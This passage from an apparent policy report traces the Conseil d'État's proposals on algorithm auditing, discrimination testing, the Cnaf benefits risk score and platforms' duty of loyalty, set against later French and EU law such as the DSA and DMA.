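Data protection law had tried to prevent discrimination by restricting the collection of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. The Conseil d'État observed that a program can now infer this information from data that seem harmless. The places people visit, the magazines they read and the words they type into a search engine may reveal their origin, politics or sexual orientation with high probability. To prevent this, a 2013 French law on airline passenger data excluded all data likely to reveal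 such characteristics. The aim is sensible, but data that don't reveal these characteristics individually can reveal them when combined.

The problem still arises in credit. The CNIL (2026) stated in its May 2026 summary of responses to its consultation on lending that lenders may process the labels on an applicant's bank transactions to assess spending, provided they sort them into general categories that do not reveal sensitive data. Otherwise, a lender could infer an applicant's religion or health from a payment to a church or a clinic. The rule removes the most obvious clues, but category totals may still correlate with group membership.

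The Conseil rejected companies' frequent claim that trade secrecy and complexity make their algorithms "black boxes" that nobody can check. An inspector can submit many inputs, record the outputs and look for statistical patterns without seeing the code. The same method can show whether a search engine favours its owner's services.

In the simplest test for discrimination, an inspector submits pairs of loan applications that differ in one respect and compares the scores. This is harder when the sensitive data are hidden. If the program never asks for religion, the inspector has to vary details that might reveal it, such as shopping habits or neighbourhood, so she needs some idea of what to look for.

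### Sweeney's test of online advertising

The Conseil's main evidence that the method works was *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) by Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard. In the United States, companies sell information from public records, including arrests, and advertise next to the search results for people's names. Sweeney noticed that some of these advertisements were neutral, while others suggested the person had been arrested.

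She took first names that earlier research had found were given mostly to black or mostly to white babies, and collected the full names of real people who bore them. She then searched for 2,184 such names on two websites, Google's own and that of the news agency Reuters, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. On the Reuters site, one company, Instant Checkmate, accounted for more than 1,100 of the advertisements she recorded:

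| First name associated with | Advertisements | Share using the word "arrest" |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 488 | 60% |
| White people | 638 | 48% |

A name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was less than one in a thousand. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name.

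The Conseil wrote that arrest advertisements appeared "much more often" for names common among black people. That description fits certain names better than the whole sample. On one of the two sites, names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up these advertisements in over 80% of searches, compared with under 30% for names such as Jill and Emma. The Conseil also called the discrimination unlawful, which Sweeney's experiment could not establish. Sweeney noted only that the gap was large enough to fail a rule of thumb that American agencies use in employment cases.

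She also could not tell what had caused the pattern. Instant Checkmate might have chosen harsher wording for some names, though the company said it had supplied the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first names. Google's system favoured the wording that attracted the most clicks, so users' clicks could also have produced the pattern. The recorded advertisements fit both explanations, which would require different remedies.

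Testing a program's results has further limits. A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try and the version of the program in use that day. It cannot show whether predictions were correct without data on what happened afterwards. Testers also need to know, or guess, which group people belong to. Sweeney, for example, used first names as a substitute for race. French law severely restricts the recording of ethnic origin, which protects people from misuse of this information but also makes ethnic discrimination harder to measure. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

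### Who would do the testing

Proposal 25 gave the job of testing algorithms for discrimination to the CNIL, whose inspectors could already demand access to programs and data under article 44 of the 1978 act. The Conseil d'État thought the CNIL lacked people able to use this power. It recommended hiring data scientists from courses recently opened at leading French engineering and business schools, and accepted that a public body would have to pay well to compete with private employers.

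It also reported a proposal from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's book *Big Data* for a new profession of "algorithmists", who would audit algorithms under professional rules like those for doctors or company auditors. None of the study's 50 proposals creates such a profession. The nearest is proposal 19, under which accredited independent bodies would periodically certify the riskiest data processing at the operator's expense. The GDPR made certification voluntary.

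Le Ray (2014), in *Question écrite n° 67502*, asked the government what it would do about proposal 25. The question lapsed unanswered in June 2017, when the parliamentary term ended. Some of the expertise came later from other initiatives. In 2020 the government set up PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators study digital platforms, and in January 2023 the CNIL created an AI department, initially with five people.

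### The family benefits algorithm

The hardest French test of both proposals is the risk score used by the local offices of Cnaf, the national family benefits agency. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the scoring program processes the data of 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores a month. Cnaf (2026) describes it as a decision aid that helps inspectors target the riskiest files, alongside other methods such as looking for inconsistencies.

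In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the deputy Catherine Couturier wrote that an earlier version of the CAF's algorithm gave each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added the coefficients together and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the conversion was the usual logistic one, the highest coefficient multiplied the odds of the predicted outcome by about 2.4, and the lowest cut them by more than half. The model was opaque to recipients because it was kept secret, since the arithmetic is simple enough for an official to explain line by line.

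The 2016 Act may not settle the matter, because a risk score leads to a check, and an official takes any decision on the benefit later, based on what the check finds. One can argue that this decision no longer rests on the algorithm, even though the household would not have faced it without the score. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the deputy Paula Forteza asked the health minister how Cnaf was applying the duty to tell people about algorithms.

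On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État (case 498440). They object to the scale of the surveillance and to discrimination against the poorest recipients. They also argue that targeting single-parent families discriminates directly on grounds of sex. Mothers head more than four in five such families in France, so the argument closely matches the Conseil's 2014 point about harmless-looking data. Direct sex discrimination is much harder to defend than indirect discrimination, which a public body can justify by showing that a rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

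Outsiders cannot test this system as Sweeney tested advertisements, because they cannot submit thousands of invented families. The claimants instead gave the court a study by Cnaf's own statistics department, which covers both the model used until the end of 2025 and its replacement. Cnaf published the new model in January 2026. In its February brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said that it had asked for the older model, which was in force when the challenged decision was made, and received no reply.

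By January 2026 the number of organisations had grown to 25, and the Défenseur des droits had sent the court an opinion that, according to the claimants, confirms serious discrimination. La Quadrature du Net wanted the judges to refer the case to the CJEU and expected a public hearing in the spring.

Cnaf has since made changes, such as a charter on algorithms and an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit recipients (Cnaf, 2026). According to notes from a committee working group (Cnaf, 2025), a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid. Random checks would spread the burden evenly and reveal errors that the model misses, a blind spot that GAMIN had too.

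### Fairness and supervision in the 2022 study

Even complete data would not be enough to show whether such a system is fair. Suppose Cnaf has overpaid 100 families in one group of 1,000 and 50 in another group of the same size. In each group, a score flags half of the overpaid families, and half of the families it flags are overpaid. The score treats the groups alike on these two measures, but it also flags 50 of the 900 correctly paid families in the first group (5.6%) and 25 of the 950 in the second (2.6%). Correctly paid families in the first group are therefore about twice as likely to face a check.

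In 2014 the Conseil d'État treated discrimination as something tests could detect. In 2022 it asked designers to choose openly between ideas of fairness, which is an advance because it accepted that somebody has to decide which measure of fairness matters most. It also broadened its treatment of transparency to cover documentation and audits as well as information for the people concerned. The 2022 study acknowledged that a deep learning system's reasoning is difficult to reconstruct. This is a bigger problem for proposal 24 than for proposal 25, since an inspector can compare a system's results without being able to explain them.

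The Conseil's plans for the CNIL grew from a few data scientists to a profound transformation. The 2022 study proposed making it the national authority for supervising AI systems, responsible for protecting rights and for encouraging innovation and public performance. A single authority would be easier for citizens to find. But the CNIL would then have to judge systems whose adoption it was supposed to encourage, and the two tasks would conflict in a case like Cnaf's.

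In September 2025, the French government presented a plan, which needed legislation, to divide supervision of the AI Act among several authorities. The consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) would coordinate, the CNIL would cover areas such as biometric identification and policing, and the banking supervisor ACPR would cover credit scoring. The Act allows authorities that protect fundamental rights to demand a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is insufficient, to request technical tests, much as in proposal 25.

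The CNIL also continues to enforce the GDPR wherever AI systems process personal data, sometimes through its counterparts abroad. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. According to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*, the Dutch authority, working with the CNIL, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers.

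## The duty of loyalty for online platforms

Platform algorithms affect the income of hotels and musicians as well as Uber drivers, because a hotel's bookings depend on its place in search results and a musician's audience depends on what a video site recommends. The rules on automated decisions do little to help hotels and musicians, since a ranking places thousands of businesses at once and rarely involves assessing a person. For these cases, the Conseil d'État's 2014 study proposed a duty of loyalty (*loyauté*), which platforms would owe to the people and businesses that use them.

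### Neither publishers nor passive hosts

Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 and the French statute that applied it in 2004, a website was usually either a publisher or a host. Publishers choose what they put online and are liable for it, much as a newspaper is. Hosts store what other people supply, and in France they are liable only if they know that something is manifestly unlawful and fail to remove it promptly. The directive protected hosts on the assumption that a passive service does not know what it stores.

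The Conseil d'État found this split outdated, because search engines, social networks and marketplaces also index, rank and recommend what others supply. In 2011 the CJEU held that eBay could not claim a host's protection if it played an active role, for example by optimising how sellers' offers were presented. Courts disagreed about Google. In November 2013 a Paris court found that its search results involved editorial choices, and five weeks later the Paris court of appeal treated its advertising service as a host. Companies could exploit the confusion by claiming neutrality in one case, to limit their liability, and editorial freedom in another, to avoid justifying their rankings.

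The Conseil expected the courts to go on to deny host status to social networks, sharing sites and app stores. It did not welcome this, because a platform that is liable for everything its users post will censor them. It proposed a third legal category for platforms, which would keep a host's limited liability without having to be passive.

The feared wave of judgments did not come. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the CJEU held that YouTube did not lose its protection merely because it indexed videos and recommended them automatically. But the court kept the active-role test, and some of the uncertainty remained.

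Proposal 3 defined platforms as services that rank or reference content, goods or services supplied by third parties and shared on the platform's site. The definition covers search engines, social networks, sharing sites, marketplaces, app stores, news aggregators and price-comparison sites. It excludes Netflix and Spotify, which choose their whole catalogue and hold the rights to distribute it. One company can be both a platform for its users' videos and a publisher of its own.

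Whether a service counts as a platform therefore depends on who selects its catalogue, even though the Conseil created the category because of the power that ranking gives a service. Spotify would owe no duty of loyalty to a little-known singer, although its recommendations may matter more to her than being in the catalogue.

### Why platforms cannot be neutral

The Conseil wanted a different principle, neutrality, for the telecoms operators that carry internet traffic. They would have to treat all data equally, whatever its sender, recipient or content, with exceptions for cases like congestion. The EU adopted a rule of this kind in 2015. Some operators argued that platforms should be neutral too, since they control access to content at least as much. The Conseil replied that a search engine cannot treat all websites equally, because people use it to sort them.

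The Conseil d'État took the idea of loyalty from the American legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who compares a search engine to an adviser. An adviser has to prefer some options to others but may not slant the advice for its own reasons. The Conseil defines loyalty as ranking in good faith, without altering the ranking or diverting it to purposes unrelated to users' interest. A platform may choose its ranking criteria as long as they serve that interest.

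This leaves open what is in users' interest. A feed built to maximise clicks gives people what they choose at each moment, but it may still limit what they see in a way they would reject if asked. The Conseil left such questions to judges, who would work out what loyalty requires as disputes arose.

Proposal 6 turned the principle into five obligations. A platform would have to:

- rank by criteria relevant to giving users the best service;
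- inform users about those criteria;
- state in clear, accessible and non-discriminatory terms which lawful content it removes;
- let people respond when it removes something they posted;
- warn business users, with reasonable time to reply, before changing its content policy or its algorithm in a way likely to affect their ranking.

The Conseil asked platforms to explain the general logic of their algorithms, but not to disclose the source code, which is a trade secret and would help few consumers. Its call for advance notice of changes had a precedent in Google's 2010 promise to give the French competition authority three months' notice before tightening the content rules of its advertising service. The Conseil also wanted platforms to estimate, where technically feasible, how a new algorithm would change each business's ranking. It did not discuss the problem that advance notice also helps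 people who manipulate rankings.

### A search engine that puts itself first

Suppose a search engine scores price-comparison services for usefulness. Two rivals get 80 and 75, and the engine's own service gets 70. The engine then adds 15 points to its own service's score, which puts it first with 85. Under proposal 6, the engine may decide what counts as useful, and it may rank its own service first if that service scores highest on those criteria. Adding the 15 points is disloyal because who owns a service doesn't affect how useful it is to the user.

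However, the Conseil accepted that a platform could promote its own services if it clearly separated them from the results ranked by relevance. A search engine could then stop boosting its own service in the ranking and instead put it in a labelled box at the top of the page, where it might take just as many clicks from rivals. The study does not explain when such a box would count as forbidden favouritism.

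The example follows a real dispute, which was before the European Commission when the Conseil wrote. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own comparison service, Google Shopping, and the CJEU upheld the fine in September 2024. In November 2025 a court in Berlin ordered Google to pay about 465 million euros in damages to Idealo, a German rival. Google said it would appeal. These rulings rest on competition law, which applies only to dominant companies and took seven years to produce a fine. Lawmakers have since added other rules, which treat the same search engine very differently:

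| Text | Whom it covers | What the search engine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals 3 and 6 (2014) | All platforms | Drop the bonus, or promote its service separately |
| Digital Republic Act (2016) | Platforms dealing with consumers | Disclose how it ranks and that it owns the service |
| Platform-to-business regulation (2019) | Search engines and intermediaries dealing with businesses | Disclose its main criteria and any favour to its own service |
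| Digital Markets Act (2022) | Designated "gatekeepers" | Rank without favouring its own service |

The French Parliament acted first, although the Conseil had thought a national category of platforms hard to reconcile with the e-commerce directive. The 2016 Act defined platform operators much as proposal 3 had, but also included services that bring parties together without ranking them. It required operators to give consumers "loyal, clear and transparent" information on how they rank, and on any ownership tie or payment that influences the ranking. Loyalty now applied to the information, so a platform could favour itself as long as it disclosed this. According to *Les réseaux sociaux*, the Conseil d'État's 2022 annual study on social networks, the Act clarified platforms' duties but set no penalties strong enough to deter breaches.

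The Conseil's legal doubt was well founded. In 2023 the CJEU held, in a case about an Austrian law, that a member state may not impose general obligations on online services established elsewhere in the Union. This limits what France can require of companies such as Google and Meta, which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

The 2019 EU regulation gave businesses some of what proposal 6 had offered. Marketplaces and app stores must state their main ranking criteria in their terms, give reasons for suspending a seller, and announce changes to the terms, normally at least 15 days ahead. They still do not have to warn sellers of a new algorithm that leaves the terms unchanged, or estimate its effects. Search engines only have to keep their description of the ranking criteria up to date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws covered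 most of the same matters.

Only the Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the bonus itself. The DMA comes from competition policy, but the Conseil had considered something similar in 2014. A French Senate report had suggested treating Google and Facebook as essential infrastructure, open to all on equal terms. The Conseil rejected this because businesses usually have other ways to become known. It was more open to rules that would bind dominant platforms in advance. It thought the usual conditions for such rules seemed to be met in some sectors, partly because European competition cases were so slow, but it left their design to more detailed economic analysis.

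The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Gatekeepers that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. The strictest part of the 2014 duty is now law for a handful of companies, whereas the Conseil d'État wanted it to apply to every comparison site and app store. The narrower scope is defensible because users can leave a small disloyal platform more easily than a dominant one, provided they notice the disloyalty.

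### Removing content

A platform may take a post down because it is unlawful or because it breaks the platform's own rules. Some critics told the Conseil that platforms had too much power to remove content, and others that they used it too little. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected to private deals such as one between American copyright holders and five internet providers. In its view, these deals used contracts to introduce measures that elected parliaments had refused to enact, and offered no right of appeal. Copyright holders complained that hosts could wait to be notified of copied works, although software now made these much easier to find.

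Some critics called the platforms' role "private policing", as Blocman (2014) notes in *Digital technology and fundamental rights*, an English summary of the study. The Conseil replied that courts could not examine every disputed video or insult, and that the harm would continue while people waited for a judgment. It added that companies bear some responsibility for carrying content that the law forbids.

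The practical argument is hard to answer. The argument from principle is weaker, because it justifies removing unlawful posts but does not show that a company should decide doubtful cases. In those cases a platform has good reason to delete too much, since it loses little by removing a lawful post and may be liable for keeping an unlawful one. The Conseil's safeguard was to let the author respond, and the platform would no longer have to remove the post if she gave convincing evidence that it was lawful. American copyright law goes further, because the author's objection gets the work restored unless the complainant goes to court in time.

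The requirement of clear criteria concerns lawful content, although Blocman described it as applying to illegal content. The difference matters because statutes already define what is illegal, while platforms write their own rules on lawful content. The Conseil accepted that platforms may exclude lawful material as part of their freedom of contract. However, it wrote that one private company setting the limits of expression for hundreds of millions of people "is not a normal situation". Proposal 10 encouraged platforms to consult users on their rules. Clear criteria prevent arbitrary removals, but they don't prevent a platform from adopting harsh rules.

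Proposal 28 confirmed that platforms would have the same limited liability as hosts. In return, an administrative authority could order a platform or host to block re-uploads of a removed item for a set period. The Conseil considered this compatible with the EU's ban on general monitoring because each order would be temporary and cover specific content. However, even an order covering a single video would require a platform to compare that video with everything users upload.

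Automatic filters also make mistakes and may treat a lawful parody as a copy. Proposal 29 would require platforms that use filters voluntarily to explain how the filters work and to report each year on how many items were removed and what was done to prevent excessive blocking. The Conseil did not think excessive blocking was common enough to require official approval of filters in advance.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, contains stronger versions of several of these safeguards. A platform must give reasons when it removes a post. Unless it is a small company, it must also offer a free complaints procedure that does not leave decisions to software alone. Its annual reports must include the error rates of its automated moderation. It must also explain the main criteria it uses to recommend content, and the largest platforms must offer at least one version of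 their recommendations that does not use profiling.

However, the DSA did not create the separate category of proposal 3. It defines an online platform as a host that also disseminates to the public what its users store. As the Conseil d'État explained in 2022, platforms remain hosts but carry heavier duties, which increase with their size. In practice, this is close to the 2014 plan of limited liability combined with extra obligations. Unlike the 2014 proposal, though, the DSA's definition does not depend on whether a service ranks content, so search engines need a separate category. The DSA also contains no general duty of loyalty from which judges could derive new obligations.

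### Prices and culture

Proposal 26, one of two further proposals on particular uses of algorithms, concerned online sellers who might use personal data to charge customers different prices. The Conseil wanted the consumer authorities to investigate before any law defined unfair practices, because nobody knew how common the practice was and some price differences, such as youth fares, are acceptable. An EU directive of 2019 instead requires sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. It does not require sellers to disclose what other customers would have paid, and it does not define which price differences are unfair.

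Proposal 27 encouraged video and music sites to take cultural diversity into account in their recommendations. French broadcasting law relied on quotas. The Conseil thought these would achieve little on a site with an enormous catalogue, where people mostly watch what the algorithm suggests. But it considered a duty to favour French or European works intrusive and preferred voluntary commitments. The EU went back to quotas in 2018, when it required on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works. It also required them to give those works prominence, which is closer to the Conseil's concern with what sites recommend.

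### Later studies and a second meaning of loyalty

The Conseil d'État returned to platforms mainly in two later annual studies. The study for 2017 dealt with "uberisation", the economic and social changes that platforms cause, and the study for 2022 dealt with social networks. In the Conseil d'État's October 2021 speech *Les réseaux sociaux* (2021), the speaker admitted that none of the members of its bureau had ever posted a video on TikTok when the bureau chose social networks as a subject.

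Most of the 17 recommendations in Conseil d'État (2022) did not call for new rules, because the DSA and DMA had settled most of the rules by the time the study was finished. For example, it suggested supporting users' associations so that they could negotiate platforms' terms, a firmer version of proposal 10.

The 2022 study on AI in public services, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, uses "loyalty" in a different sense. It treats loyalty as part of the principle of transparency, meaning that people must be told when an AI system is being used on them. An authority could meet this requirement with a notice, regardless of how the system ranked or scored people. The 2014 definition would also have been difficult to apply to public systems, because a system that selects companies for tax audits, for example, is not meant to serve the interest of those companies. The 2022 study covers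 the purpose of public systems under the principle of human primacy, which requires them to serve the general interest.

The narrower meaning predates 2022. The Conseil d'État's 2014 press kit listed loyalty in data collection among the established principles of data protection, and the 2016 Act applied the word to information. By contrast, the CNIL's 2017 report on algorithms took the principle of loyalty from the 2014 study and extended it from platforms to all algorithms, which would have to respect the interests of citizens and communities as well as individual users.
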